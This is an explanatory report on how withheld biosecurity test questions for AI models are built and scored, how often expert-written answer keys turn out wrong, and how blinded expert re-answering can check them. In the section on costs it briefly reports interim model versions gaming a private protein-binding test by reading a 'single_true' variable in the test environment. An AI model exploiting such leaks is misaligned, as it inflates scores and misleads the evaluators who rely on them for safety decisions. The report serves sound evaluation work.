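# Independent expert checking of unpublished biosecurity test questions for AI models

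## What are withheld biology test questions, and why do they need outside checking?

Several companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, test new models for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Outside organizations such as SecureBio (a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risks) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation run their own tests. Much of this testing resembles an exam in which the model answers questions about laboratory work and a grader compares each answer with the one the question's author wrote. Unlike most exams in AI research, many of these are kept secret. The developer publishes a score in the model's system card (the public report on safety testing that accompanies a release) but not the questions.

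Any exam has mistakes. An author may misremember a temperature, or mark as false a statement that is true in many laboratories, and a candidate who knows better loses the mark. Someone eventually reports the mistakes in a public exam, but only the few people allowed to read a secret exam can report its mistakes. Independent expert checking aims to add a few specialists who did not write the questions to that group, without making the questions public.

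### The parts of a test question

An *item* is a test question with its answer options, or with its grading rubric if the answer is free text. The *answer key* is the answer the author recorded as correct. A *withheld item* is one whose owners keep its text from the public because it could inform misuse or end up in AI training data. A *validator* is an expert who checks an item they did not write.

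A multiple-choice question has one right option, so guessing among four options scores 25% on average. A multi-select question lists statements, any number of which may be true, and gives credit only for choosing every true statement and no false one. For example, a question might list four statements about pure water at sea-level pressure: it freezes at 0 °C, its ice sinks in it, it boils at 100 °C, and it is denser at 4 °C than at 20 °C. All are true except the one about ice, so someone who chooses only the freezing and boiling statements gets no credit. Guessing rarely works with this format, because coin flips get four statements all right one time in 16, and ten statements one time in 1,024.

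The same strictness applies to the author. If the author wrongly believed that water is densest at 20 °C, every candidate who knew better would fail the whole item. Suppose, for illustration, that an author misjudges 2% of statements, each independently. An item with six statements would then have a wrong key with probability 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%.

Open-ended items require a written answer. The item's author supplies a *rubric*, a list of points that a good answer must contain and sometimes of points that it must not. A human or another AI model then marks the answer. A rubric can be bad even when its facts are right. For example, chemists rinse a pH electrode between samples so that traces of one do not alter the reading of the next. A rubric that requires the word "carry-over" would fail a chemist who gave that explanation without using the word.

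A model's score is hard to interpret without a comparison, so test builders usually collect an *expert baseline*, the score of human experts on the same items under stated conditions. They also worry about *contamination*, where a model has been exposed to an item, its answer or a close copy before the test and may be reproducing the answer from memory.

### The main tests

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) appears most often. SecureBio, which wrote it, describes it in a 2026 assessment of OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 as 322 questions on practical virology. The questions cover methods with dual-use potential, meaning they are useful in medicine but could also be used to cause harm, and exclude general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), PhD-level virologists, some of them still doctoral candidates, wrote and peer-reviewed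 the questions. The model being tested reads a laboratory scenario, sometimes with an image, and picks the true statements from a list of four to ten.

SecureBio built two text-only tests on the same pattern. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers laboratory work with pathogens an expert panel considered especially worrying. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs. SecureBio's World Class Biology set is open-ended and is meant to test knowledge that only a handful of specialists have.

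OpenAI has its own question sets, including one made with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific on tacit knowledge (know-how picked up by doing the work or knowing the right colleagues) and troubleshooting. For another, TroubleshootingBench, it asked scientists with PhDs to write out protocols they had personally used, introduce a realistic error, describe the failed result and ask what went wrong. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the scientists submitted more than 100 protocols, and that a quality check between experts and a manual filter removed about half, leaving 52.

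Each item in *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) is a practical task rather than a conventional question. The model gets software tools and a task, such as writing a script for a liquid-handling robot, and a program checks whether the code runs and the volumes are right.

All of these are usually contrasted with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public multiple-choice set intended partly as a tool for making models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a survey for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) found WMDP's questions closer to a science quiz than to laboratory work, and thought VCT much more informative.

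| Test | Format | Size | Access to the items |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Multi-select, some images | 322 | Withheld, shared among developers |
| HPCT | Multi-select | – | Held by SecureBio |
| MBCT | Multi-select | 200 | Held by SecureBio |
| World Class Biology | Open-ended, rubric | 96 | Held by SecureBio |
| Tacit-knowledge set | Multiple choice, four options | 60 | Unpublished |
| TroubleshootingBench | Open-ended, short answer | 156 | Built on protocols not available online |
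| ABC-Bench | Computer tasks, scored by program | 3 tasks, up to 10 variants each | Tasks and scoring described in a public paper |
| WMDP | Multiple choice | 1,273 biology, 408 chemistry | Public |

### What the scores decide

OpenAI sorts models by risk level under its Preparedness Framework. A model at the "High" level in biology could give meaningful help to a novice who wants to create a known threat. To judge this, OpenAI runs four laboratory-skill tests (VCT, the tacit-knowledge set, TroubleshootingBench and an open-ended version of a public set called ProtocolQA) and compares each score with a threshold taken from experts' results. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, passed the threshold on three of the four, so OpenAI treats it as High as a precaution. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the High designation activates the associated safeguards.

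Anthropic, the developer of Claude, uses its own thresholds. In 2025 it turned on its "AI Safety Level 3" protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out the risks they guard against. In the June 2026 system card reproduced on the page *claude fable 5*, Anthropic treats its newest model as having CB-1 capabilities, which concern known weapons. It judges that the model has not crossed the CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel weapons, but calls this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. When a model is this close to a threshold, even a few wrong answer keys could affect the judgment.

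Anthropic and OpenAI both still use VCT. Anthropic lists multimodal virology among the tests in its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, and *Section 2*, an outsider's summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model a VCT score of 0.574. OpenAI reports a score of 55.78% for GPT-6 Astra, or 63.11% if every refusal counts as correct. SecureBio, which excludes refused questions, got 57.8% on a pre-release version of the model. It also ran HPCT, World Class Biology and a second version of VCT. Its April assessment of GPT-5.5 included MBCT and ABC-Bench.

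Some of these tests are becoming too easy for the best models. OpenAI is considering retiring both the tacit-knowledge set and TroubleshootingBench because models may have reached the limit of what these tests can measure. In the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a SecureBio researcher described many biology tests as pretty much saturated, and GPT-5.5 had already outscored every expert who took VCT. A weak model that contradicts the answer key is almost certainly wrong, but if the model outscores all the experts, someone should check the key.

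### Taking it on trust

In June 2025, Ho and Berg reviewed what eight AI companies had published about their biology testing. They found nothing from four of them (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek). Benchmarks, which they defined as closed questions with automatic grading, made up about 40% of the published tests at Anthropic, 50% at OpenAI and 80% at Google DeepMind.

They could say most about benchmarks, because example questions are usually available. For most of the rest, they wrote, they could do "little more than take what the labs say on trust". Their example is a trial in which Anthropic measured how much Claude Opus 4 helped people plan the acquisition of a bioweapon. People with only the internet scored 25%, and the threshold for significant additional risk was a fivefold improvement, which would be 125%. The scale may run past 100%, but Anthropic published neither the range of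 scores nor the rubric, so a reader cannot tell whether the threshold was reachable.

Ho and Berg accept that fear of spreading dangerous information explains some of the missing detail. They doubt that it explains all of it, and they seem right, because knowing the range of a scale would not help a terrorist. They also point out that a developer that finds a dangerous capability has to adopt extra safety measures, which is a reason to prefer tests by third parties. They still do not dismiss the results, and they think Anthropic was largely justified in its precautions precisely because the evidence could not settle the matter.

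The survey is more than a year old, and its findings on saturation, to which VCT was then the exception among the widely used sets, are out of date. Later readers found much the same on openness. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports with a reporting standard called STREAM, and examples of test material were among the weak points in all of them. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi complained that Google and, to a lesser degree, Anthropic mention tests from which they learned a lot and then withhold the results.

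### The case for secrecy

A troubleshooting question with its answer key is a small piece of expert advice. Several hundred of them, sorted by subject and reviewed by specialists, would make a decent tutorial, which is reason enough not to publish test questions about dangerous pathogens. Liu and colleagues make it a design principle that a biosecurity benchmark should measure dual-use skills while minimizing such information hazards.

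The misuse argument for withholding questions is weaker for sets that stick to ordinary laboratory skills, and Wallace and colleagues describe most of OpenAI's biology tests as benign proxies. Contamination is a better reason to withhold those sets. To find out how dangerous an openly released model could become, the same team deliberately trained one to be as good at biology as they could make it. Their training material included the WMDP biology and chemistry sets and several other public benchmarks, so nobody can use those questions to test that model afterwards. A model with a web browser can look up published material even if it never trained on it. For ProtocolQA, which is built on published protocols, the team had to block the websites that carry them. Because publication cannot be reversed, a developer that releases a good question probably can't rely on it for later tests.

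Withheld test questions can still be shared among AI developers. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, quoted in TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, major AI laboratories share VCT through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The public, including most of the world's virologists, does not have access to it.

### What it costs

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra describes a flaw in a public test and another in a private one. The public test was SEC-bench Pro, a cybersecurity benchmark with a public grading program. OpenAI found that the grader could not reliably trace the cause of a software flaw, improved it and reported the improvement to the maintainer, who can now fix it for everyone. The private test was a protein-binding task on proprietary data, in which the model had to pick the true binders from five candidates without being told how many there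 were. There was always exactly one, and some interim versions of the model inferred this from a variable in the test environment whose name contained "single_true". To its credit, OpenAI discovered this by reading its own transcripts and disclosed it, but no outsider could have alerted OpenAI to the problem if it had not looked.

Errors in answer keys are harder to spot than a careless variable name, and the published figures sometimes hint at them without settling anything. OpenAI's baseline for the tacit-knowledge set is the most common expert answer to each question, and this composite expert scores 80%. If the figure covers all 60 items, then on 12 of them the answer that most PhD biologists favoured is not the one in the key. The authors meant the questions to be obscure, so the experts may well have been wrong on most of the 12. Some could equally be faults in the key, and the mix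 is invisible from outside. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the variant GPT-5.5 Pro scores 81.67% on this set, which is 49 items against a threshold of 48. OpenAI weighs several tests together, so no decision hung on that one item, but the margin is small enough that a single bad key would erase it. (Experts who have re-examined other expert-written tests do find wrong keys, and not rarely.)

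Even the descriptions of the questions are hard to reconcile. In April 2026 OpenAI reported 350 virology items and a median expert score of 22.1%, but in September it reported 322 items and a mean of 22.1%. The larger number probably refers to an older version of the set, since Wallace and colleagues had called VCT an update of it in 2025. The change from median to mean looks like an error in one of the cards. The discrepancy does little harm, and readers can notice it only because both descriptions are public.

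Outside testing of models does not fill this gap by itself. SecureBio follows published principles for its independent assessments, and according to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, it published a technical report with all its scores and methods for that model, which preceded Astra. These practices make it independent of OpenAI. But when SecureBio runs VCT, it uses an answer key that its own project produced, and according to the page *SecureBio*, it also helped develop several of the tests that Anthropic uses. None of these assessments would catch an error in the key, so the developer and the outside evaluator would agree on the wrong score.

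## How often are the recorded answers wrong in tests written by experts?

Researchers who rechecked difficult, expert-written tests for AI models found fault with roughly 15% to 42% of the items. The range reflects differences in both the tests and what each group counted as an error. The figures come from mathematics tests or public questions, not from VCT or any other withheld biology test, but they give some idea of how answer keys go wrong even when the author has a doctorate and a reviewer has approved the item.

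### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

The most disputed case is the public test Humanity's Last Exam. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it because leading models were scoring above 90% on older exams. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, supplied its 2,500 questions (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice with at least five options, and the rest need a short exact answer. Biology and medicine make up 11% of the test and mathematics 41%.

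Each contributor submitted a question, its answer key and a written solution. Software then put the question to several of the best models of the time, including GPT-4o and o1. A question with an exact answer went forward only if every model failed it, while a multiple-choice question could go forward if one model answered it correctly, since that model might have guessed. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this stage. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant field then gave each question one to three reviews, and a second round picked the final set. Contributors had good reasons to persist because the 50 best questions earned $5,000 each, the next 500 earned $500 each, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper.

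Phan and colleagues asked reviewers to check whether each answer made sense as a possible response, but did not expect them to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes. Reviewers who lacked the knowledge to judge an answer were excused from this check, and those who were not convinced by an answer could mark the question "unsure". The organisers estimated that a whole review would take three to five minutes. Few people can work through an unfamiliar graduate-level problem in that time, so much of the reviewing must have concerned whether a question was clear, original and hard.

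The shortcut is understandable, because spending an hour checking each of 13,000 questions would take a single expert about seven working years. Phan and colleagues acknowledged the limitation and, after releasing the test, offered the public rewards for reporting errors. The later journal version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (*Nature*, 2026), no longer mentions five minutes. It says that the organisers did not expect reviewers to verify the full accuracy of each solution.

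### The FutureHouse audit

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, noticed errors in the biology and chemistry questions while testing its agents on them. It then audited all 321 text-only questions in those subjects. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the audit used both a literature-search agent called Crow and independent subject experts.

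FutureHouse concluded that published research directly contradicted 29% of the answers, or about 93 of the 321, with a margin of error of 3.7 percentage points. Ríos gives rounder figures, saying that the literature contradicts about 30% of the answers and supports about 50%, while the remaining 20% depend on interpretation. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that both the agent and the experts had validated, which it lists on the dataset site Hugging Face as having 149 rows, a little under half the original number.

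Some of the problems were in the questions rather than the recorded answers. FutureHouse complained of trick questions, and one that Ríos mentions asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth, by share of terrestrial matter, in a particular year. Among naturally occurring gases, the answer is radon. A contributor might prefer oganesson, an element that physicists have made a few atoms at a time. But chemists expect oganesson to be a solid at room temperature, and it is debatable whether atoms that vanish within milliseconds count as part of the Earth's matter, so two competent chemists could disagree about the answer. In other cases, the auditors found that a written solution had misapplied an official standard or overlooked important papers.

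A contradiction in the literature is strong evidence against a key, though papers can be wrong, and a search agent can misread a paper or miss the condition that makes two results compatible. FutureHouse also has some interest in the outcome, since a test whose answers all agree with published papers would suit an agent that reads published papers. That is no reason to dismiss the audit. It does mean that headlines such as The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* say a bit more than the audit established. (The full headline adds "or misleading", which is closer.)

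### The organisers' own figures

Phan and colleagues had run two audits of their own before releasing the test. In each, auditors fully solved a sample of questions from all subjects, and the question writers could answer any objections. The first audit identified types of question that often had problems, such as open-ended ones and those that relied on rounded numbers, and the team then removed or revised similar questions in the rest of the set. After the second audit, they estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public questions.

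A further review of biology, chemistry and health questions, done in response to FutureHouse, found a disagreement rate of about 18%. The rate rose to 25% if a single dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question.

| Check | Questions | What counts as a fault | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | 321 in biology and chemistry | Published research contradicts the answer | 29% ± 3.7 |
| Organisers, before release | Samples from all subjects | Experts disagree, after authors have replied | 15.4% |
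| Organisers, later review | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts disagree, with several reviewers considered | About 18% |
| Organisers, later review | Same | At least one reviewer dissents | 25% |

The pre-release audits are less well documented than a figure as precise as 15.4% suggests. Each audit covered 300 questions according to the preprint, but 200 according to the *Nature* version. The *Nature* version describes the auditors as students, while the preprint describes them as students in one place and expert reviewers in another. No whole number of questions out of 300 or 200 comes to 15.4%, so the estimate probably involves an adjustment or some excluded questions. Even with 300 questions, the sampling error would be about four percentage points either way.

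### Why 18%, 25% and 29% can describe similar questions

Differences in subject matter account for part of the gap between 15.4% and the other figures. Mathematics makes up two-fifths of the whole test, and reviewers can settle a disputed mathematical answer by finding the mistake in a proof. In biology, more answers depend on the strain, temperature or instrument. Phan and colleagues note that disagreement is often higher in health and medicine.

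Within biology and chemistry, much of the difference seems to come from the rule for how many objections count as an error. In a hypothetical test, 15% of the recorded answers are wrong, and three validators check every item independently. Each validator notices a wrong answer 70% of the time and mistakenly objects to a correct one 5% of the time. If one objection is enough, the validators flag 27% of the items, and nearly half of those have correct answers. If two of the three must object, they flag only 12% of the items and miss about a fifth of the wrong answers.

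Phan and colleagues similarly report of their own review that, in several cases, one reviewer confirmed the answer from a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed. Counting a lone dissent would have marked those questions as faulty. Phan and colleagues regard the 25% figure as close to FutureHouse's setting, and it lies just below FutureHouse's range. The comparison is rough because the organisers' subset included health questions and FutureHouse relied partly on software.

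Letting question writers respond to objections can bias the error count the other way, making it too low. The person who wrote a question usually knows more about its narrow subject than the validator does, and may win an argument that a third specialist would have decided differently. The published rate of 18% leaves out some objections that may have been right, and the 25% rate includes some that were probably wrong.

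### The reply about unpublished experience

The organisers' second objection to the audit applies especially to laboratory questions. They wanted questions that drew on contributors' own experiments, because such questions test more than what a model can find on the internet. Outside reviewers and literature searches will often be unable to confirm the answers. For example, a chemist might know that the pH meter in her laboratory takes ten minutes to settle although its manual says two, and a validator with only the manual would mark her answer wrong.

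This defence is reasonable for an answer that the literature does not mention. It is weaker against FutureHouse's main figure, which counts answers that the literature contradicts. Such an answer can be correct only if the contributor's unpublished observation is right and the published result is wrong, or if the two concern different conditions that the question should have stated. Either is possible, but the contributor should then have to provide evidence beyond their own assurance.

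The reply is also hard to reconcile with the description of the test. Phan and colleagues say in their abstract that each question has a known solution that is "unambiguous and easily verifiable". If only the person who ran the experiment can confirm an answer, it is not easily verifiable, even if it is true, and nobody else can distinguish it from a confident mistake.

The *Nature* version adds that some outside reviewers misunderstood multiple-choice questions that required the most plausible of the listed options, and looked instead for sources that would support an answer to an open-ended question. This objection seems fair where it applies, because the recorded answer can be right without a paper stating it outright if the other four options are clearly worse. But only 24% of the test is multiple choice, and the recorded answer to a question that requires one exact answer can't be justified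 by comparing it with worse options.

### How a difficulty filter collects wrong keys

Ríos attributes much of the high error rate to quick reviews combined with the rule that a question could enter the test only if models failed it. The rule's effect is less obvious than that of quick reviews, because requiring questions to be hard seems like it would improve them.

A model can fail a question because it does not know the answer, or because it does and the key is wrong. The filter keeps the question in either case. It therefore keeps almost all questions with wrong keys, but removes most of those with correct keys, since good models answer many of them correctly.

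Suppose contributors submit 10,000 questions, of which 9,500 have correct keys and 500 (5%) have wrong ones. Suppose also that the models' answers match 80% of the correct keys but only 2% of the wrong ones. The filter then removes 7,600 questions with correct keys, leaving 1,900, and 10 with wrong keys, leaving 490. Filtering alone has raised the share of questions with wrong keys from 5% to 20.5% (490 of 2,390).

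In general, let *e* be the proportion of wrong keys at submission, *c* the proportion of correct keys that the models match, and *w* the proportion of wrong keys that they match. The proportion of wrong keys among the survivors is

e(1 − w) / [e(1 − w) + (1 − e)(1 − c)].

The result depends heavily on *c*, which rises as models improve. With *e* still at 5% and *w* at 2%:

| Correct keys that models match | Surviving questions with correct keys | Surviving questions with wrong keys | Proportion wrong |
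|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 490 | 9% |
| 80% | 1,900 | 490 | 21% |
| 90% | 950 | 490 | 34% |
| 95% | 475 | 490 | 51% |

So the same authors, making mistakes at the same rate, would produce a much worse test if they filtered it against a stronger model. In the last row, a question that survived the filter more likely than not did so because its recorded answer is wrong.

The value of *w* matters much less. It could be higher than the 2% in the original example, because models may share an author's misconception, perhaps learned from the same textbook, or match a wrong key by chance on a multiple-choice question. But raising *w* to 20% lowers the proportion of wrong keys only from 20.5% to 17.4%. Review after the filter helps more, if it is thorough. Reviewers who caught half of the 490 wrong keys and discarded no good questions would lower the proportion to 11%, still more than twice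 the rate at submission.

These numbers are invented, but figures from Humanity's Last Exam allow a rough comparison. About 13,000 questions passed the filter from 70,000 attempts, or 19%. If nearly every question with a wrong key passed, the filter could have multiplied the proportion of wrong keys by a little over five, turning a 3% error rate among submissions into about 16%. The true factor may well be different, because contributors could revise a question and try again, so some attempts were not new questions, and no one has published how many wrong keys the later reviews removed. Still, mistakes by a small share of experts could produce error rates like the ones the auditors found.

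The incentives add to the problem. An author who has made an honest mistake sees that every model's answer differs from their own, takes this as a sign that the question is good, and can win a prize for submitting it. Selecting questions that models fail also favours ambiguous questions, and questions that models answered correctly but in a form the automatic grader did not recognise. The organisers knew about the grading problem and told reviewers to double-check that the models had failed. Separating hard questions from faulty ones afterwards takes another round of checking, like the one the later project HLE-Verified carried out.

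### MMLU and FrontierMath

Wrong answer keys were common before anyone filtered questions in this way. MMLU, for years the standard general-knowledge exam for language models, has multiple-choice questions that cover 57 subjects and were collected by students from online sources, including practice exams. Gema and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, checked a sample by hand, labelled the type of each error and traced questions to their original source where they could. They found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined, and estimated that about 6.5% of all MMLU questions contain errors.

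The virology figure is weak evidence about biosecurity tests, because virologists did not write the virology questions to test AI models, and the errors include unclear questions and faulty options as well as wrong keys. The figure mainly shows how much one subject's error rate can differ from the average of a large test, which is a reason not to apply an overall rate to a biology subset. Gema and colleagues also tried to correct the errors automatically and found this difficult even when they supplied the error types.

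FrontierMath is much closer to a withheld test, except that its subject is mathematics. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted its problems, and a typical one takes a researcher several hours to solve. Epoch AI, which runs the test, keeps the problems unpublished. In May 2026, Epoch announced on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. A month later it released a corrected version, which addressed errors in 42% of problems, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026).

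According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 147, or 42%. It corrected or removed 19 of the 50 research-level problems in the top tier (38%) and 128 of the other 300 (43%), so the faults were not confined to the most difficult material. The update changed problem statements and evaluation procedures as well as answers, so the proportion of problems with wrong recorded answers may be considerably lower than 42%.

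FrontierMath had specialist authors, expert vetting and questions with definite answers, which is most of what a careful secret test needs. Its original collection was complete by June 2025, and the correction came almost a year later. Epoch AI deserves credit for publishing an embarrassing number, which it did without releasing the problems. Until the correction, however, outsiders were comparing models on a test in which two in five problems needed repair.

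### What applies to secret biology questions

The figures of 18%, 29% and 42% should not be applied to VCT. Humanity's Last Exam collected questions from a large crowd, offered prizes for defeating models and reviewed the submissions quickly. It also banned content related to weapons of mass destruction, so its biology questions differ by design. Virologists peer reviewed VCT, and many protocols were discarded in making TroubleshootingBench, so both tests could have far fewer errors.

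Other features of the biology tests could leave more wrong answers. Multi-select items give an author several chances to get the key wrong. Practical laboratory knowledge, unlike mathematics, varies between laboratories, and the person who wrote a question may know more about it than anyone else. Nobody can work out from first principles whether these features outweigh the ones that could leave fewer wrong answers.

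The filter's effect is more likely to carry over to other tests than any of the rates, because it does not depend on the subject. It applies to any test whose builders discarded the questions that models could answer, and outsiders would need to know whether they did so and which models they used. More tests may soon be filtered this way, since keeping only the questions that models still get wrong is an obvious way to keep using a saturated biology test. Builders who do this without first rechecking the keys will discard most of their good questions and keep most of the questions with wrong keys.

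FutureHouse's method would be harder to apply to unpublished biosecurity questions. It worked because the questions were public and many of the answers could be checked against published facts. A literature search can't confirm or refute many of the answers in TroubleshootingBench or the tests of tacit knowledge, so checking them requires someone with hands-on experience.

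## How do experts check an answer without being shown it first?

In *blinded re-answering*, a validator gets only the question and must answer it before seeing the key or the author's reasoning. The validator then sees both and says whether they have changed their mind. If the validator still disagrees, the author replies and a third person decides whether to keep, repair or drop the item. Test builders call this last stage *adjudication*.

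A question about Tris, a common laboratory buffer, shows why it matters that experts answer before seeing the author's answer. Tris becomes more alkaline as it cools, by roughly 0.03 pH units per degree. Suppose an item asks for the pH at 4 °C of a Tris solution that was set to 8.0 at 25 °C. The right answer is about 8.6, but the author remembered the size of the shift and not its direction, and recorded 7.4. A reviewer who reads the author's explanation may well accept it, because everything in it is true except the sign. A chemist who works out the pH without seeing that explanation will probably write 8.6, and the mismatch will expose the error.

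### Who answers, and what they see

Validators should come from outside the team that wrote the test, since colleagues tend to share assumptions and may already have discussed the question. *AgentVidBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents answer questions about videos, used reviewers who were only partly independent. Five people wrote its 100 questions, and for each question, two team members who had not written it solved it without the answer key.

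Matching validators to items takes care because expertise is narrower than job titles suggest. The *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026), which corrects questions in an existing bioinformatics test, argues that no single expert is likely to know all the relevant biology, statistics and software, so complex tasks may need several specialists. The owner of a secret test can do most of the matching from topic labels before showing any items to outsiders. Validators also need an easy way to say an item is outside their field, because the owner can't tell a forced guess from an expert's objection.

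A blind check requires hiding the answer key and any other material that reveals the answer. For *InsClaimBench* (2026), a test about insurance claims, experts received the complete claim files and the rules but not the reference labels, the rationales or the payout decisions. Two pairs of experts worked this way on separate samples, and the members of each pair agreed with each other on just over 91% of judgments. For a biology question, the hidden material would include the question writer's name, earlier reviewers' comments and the models' answers.

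Validators should record their answer, how confident they are, their reasons and any source they relied on. On a multi-select item, they should mark every statement true or false so that the adjudicator can see exactly where they differ from the key. The owner then locks the response so that nobody can change it later.

Experts can instead rate the questions and rubrics, which takes less work. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a set of 149 questions about laboratory protocols, had at least two reviewers with PhDs rate each question and its rubric for qualities such as scientific soundness and accuracy, and kept only the highly rated questions. Ratings can catch many problems, including badly framed questions that an expert could still answer. But rating a rubric as accurate is easier than writing an answer and finding out whether the rubric would accept it.

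Blind answering exposed mistakes in *AgentVidBench*. The reviewers flagged 22 of the 100 questions, mostly because one of them had chosen a different option or found the wording ambiguous. After further review, the authors corrected seven answer keys, replaced one question and clarified the wording of 23. Each question had 26 options, so the reviewers would rarely have matched a wrong key by luck.

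### What the reveal adds

Experts also forget things. A validator might answer 8.0 to the Tris question because they forgot that the buffer's pH changes with temperature. If the key is 8.6, they will recognise their mistake as soon as they see it. If they were never shown the key, their mistake would count as evidence against a correct key.

Revealing the answer also brings back some of the pressure to defer, so validators who change their minds should have to explain why. Another chemist can check a reason like "I forgot that the pH of Tris changes with temperature", but not one like "the author is probably right". The blind answer should stay on record whatever the final verdict, because it is the only one that gives evidence of how hard the item is.

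Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) used both stages in *Tampered ML* to check a test in which AI models compare two designs for a machine-learning experiment, one of which contains a planted flaw. Validators first chose the design they thought was sounder, or said the comparison was unclear, and gave their reasons. They then saw which design was the original and what the flaw was meant to be, and labelled the item valid, ambiguous or invalid. They accepted 166 of the 210 items in a sample weighted towards difficult ones. For most of the other 44, they agreed that the planted change altered the experiment, but not that it clearly made the experiment worse.

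Laboratory questions probably get many verdicts of that kind, since two laboratories can do the same job differently and both succeed. A form with only "right" and "wrong" as options would hide this. However, Ebadian and colleagues had only one validator for each of the 44 items, so no item received a second opinion.

### Settling a disagreement

The question's author should have a chance to reply, as in the review of Humanity's Last Exam that brought disagreement down from 25% to 18%. But in another audit of that test, Phan and colleagues passed each flagged error between organisers, authors and auditors until they reached consensus, which gives a stubborn author something close to a veto. It would be safer for the author to reply in writing, with evidence, to a specialist who neither wrote nor checked the question.

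That adjudicator can repair the item, drop it or mark it as uncertain. A repaired item needs a new validator, because the previous ones now know the answer. Dropping an item makes sense when it has no single defensible answer and rewording wouldn't give it one. The "uncertain" label is for items whose answer the evidence doesn't settle, and the owner can then calculate a model's score with and without them.

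If the test is already in use, changing a key also changes scores that people are comparing. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on multi-stage data analysis, fixed its scoring before its experts' blind review. A majority of the experts disagreed with the recorded label in five of 60 cases, and the coordinator flagged these cases but left the labels unchanged. Freezing the labels prevents anyone from adjusting a key to suit a favoured model. It is a poor permanent policy for a test that informs safety decisions, because the owner would keep using answers that most of the experts had rejected.

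### GPQA's two specialists

The best-known example of blind expert validation is GPQA, a public set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry from 2023. Its builders paid specialists to write questions and to answer questions written by others in their field. One specialist answered each question and commented on it, its writer revised it, and a second specialist answered the revised version. Three people from outside the field then tried the question, spending more than 35 minutes on average, to test whether a determined outsider could answer it. The whole set cost about $120,000, or very roughly two hours of paid time per question.

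Before any filtering, the specialists' answers matched the key 65% of the time. The builders read all the responses and found that in about a quarter of the mismatches, the specialist had described a mistake of their own. Counting those cases as agreement raises the rate to 74% and leaves up to 26% of the questions in doubt. Some of that 26% must also be mistakes the specialists did not acknowledge, rather than errors in the key.

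The most widely used version, GPQA Diamond, contains only questions on which both specialists matched the key, or one matched it and the other had made a clear mistake. Errors still got through. On one physics question, the first specialist admitted to a careless mistake and said they liked the question a lot. The second pointed out that its wording was technically wrong, but the wording stayed because the builders had allowed for only one revision, after the first specialist's review. Another mistake, in one of the formulas, was found after publication. A physicist could still tell which option was meant to be correct, so the flaws may have led few people to answer wrongly, but the first specialist did not raise them even after seeing the question and its key.

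Epoch AI's *rip classic benchmarks* describes GPQA as clearly saturated, so its questions are no longer very useful for evaluating the best models. The procedure for checking those questions remains more useful, although it suits some tests much more than others.

### BioEVAL's late audit

Builders can plan a thorough review and still test models before finishing it. In *BioEVAL*, Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026) describe a bioengineering test by 22 research groups that includes 380 multiple-choice questions. They included only subfields with at least two participating groups, so that one group could review another's questions. But they tested 21 models before completing this cross-group review for the whole set. By then, the group that wrote each question had reviewed it, and a central check had covered its format, answer key and explanations.

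After testing the models, the consortium audited 40 questions: the 20 that the fewest models had answered correctly, and 20 from those that every model had answered correctly. Seventeen reviewers received them in one shuffled list and cast 231 votes to retain, revise or remove questions. The consortium kept 19, sent 19 back for revision and removed two. Ye and colleagues then excluded the 21 questions that were removed or needed revision and recalculated the models' scores on the remaining 359.

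Sixteen of the 21 came from the hard half, which is no great surprise. The five from the easy half may matter more, because 340 questions have had no such audit. If those had problems only as often as the easy ones, about 85 would need revision. (That is a rough guess from a sample of 20, and revision often means clearer wording rather than a new key.)

The audit was "blinded" in that reviewers did not know how the models had done. Ye and colleagues do not say that reviewers answered before seeing the key, and they acknowledge that reviewers may have known who wrote each question. Some reviewers returned only a chosen answer, with no comment, and the team counted each of these as a vote to retain the question. As stated, this rule ignores whether the answer matched the key, so the team could have counted an answer that contradicted the key as a vote to retain the question.

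Their rules for combining votes were more careful. An abstention reduced the number of votes rather than counting as approval. Consensus required at least three votes and a two-thirds majority on whether the question needed any change. A question that split the panel went back for revision. A question with fewer than three votes and no objection stayed in, which is lenient. The coordinating team made the final decisions about answer keys and also controlled access to the full question set. Ye and colleagues list this concentration of authority as a limitation and want a standing panel from several institutions to take over disputed questions. For future releases, they plan to finish the cross-group review and freeze the questions before running any model.

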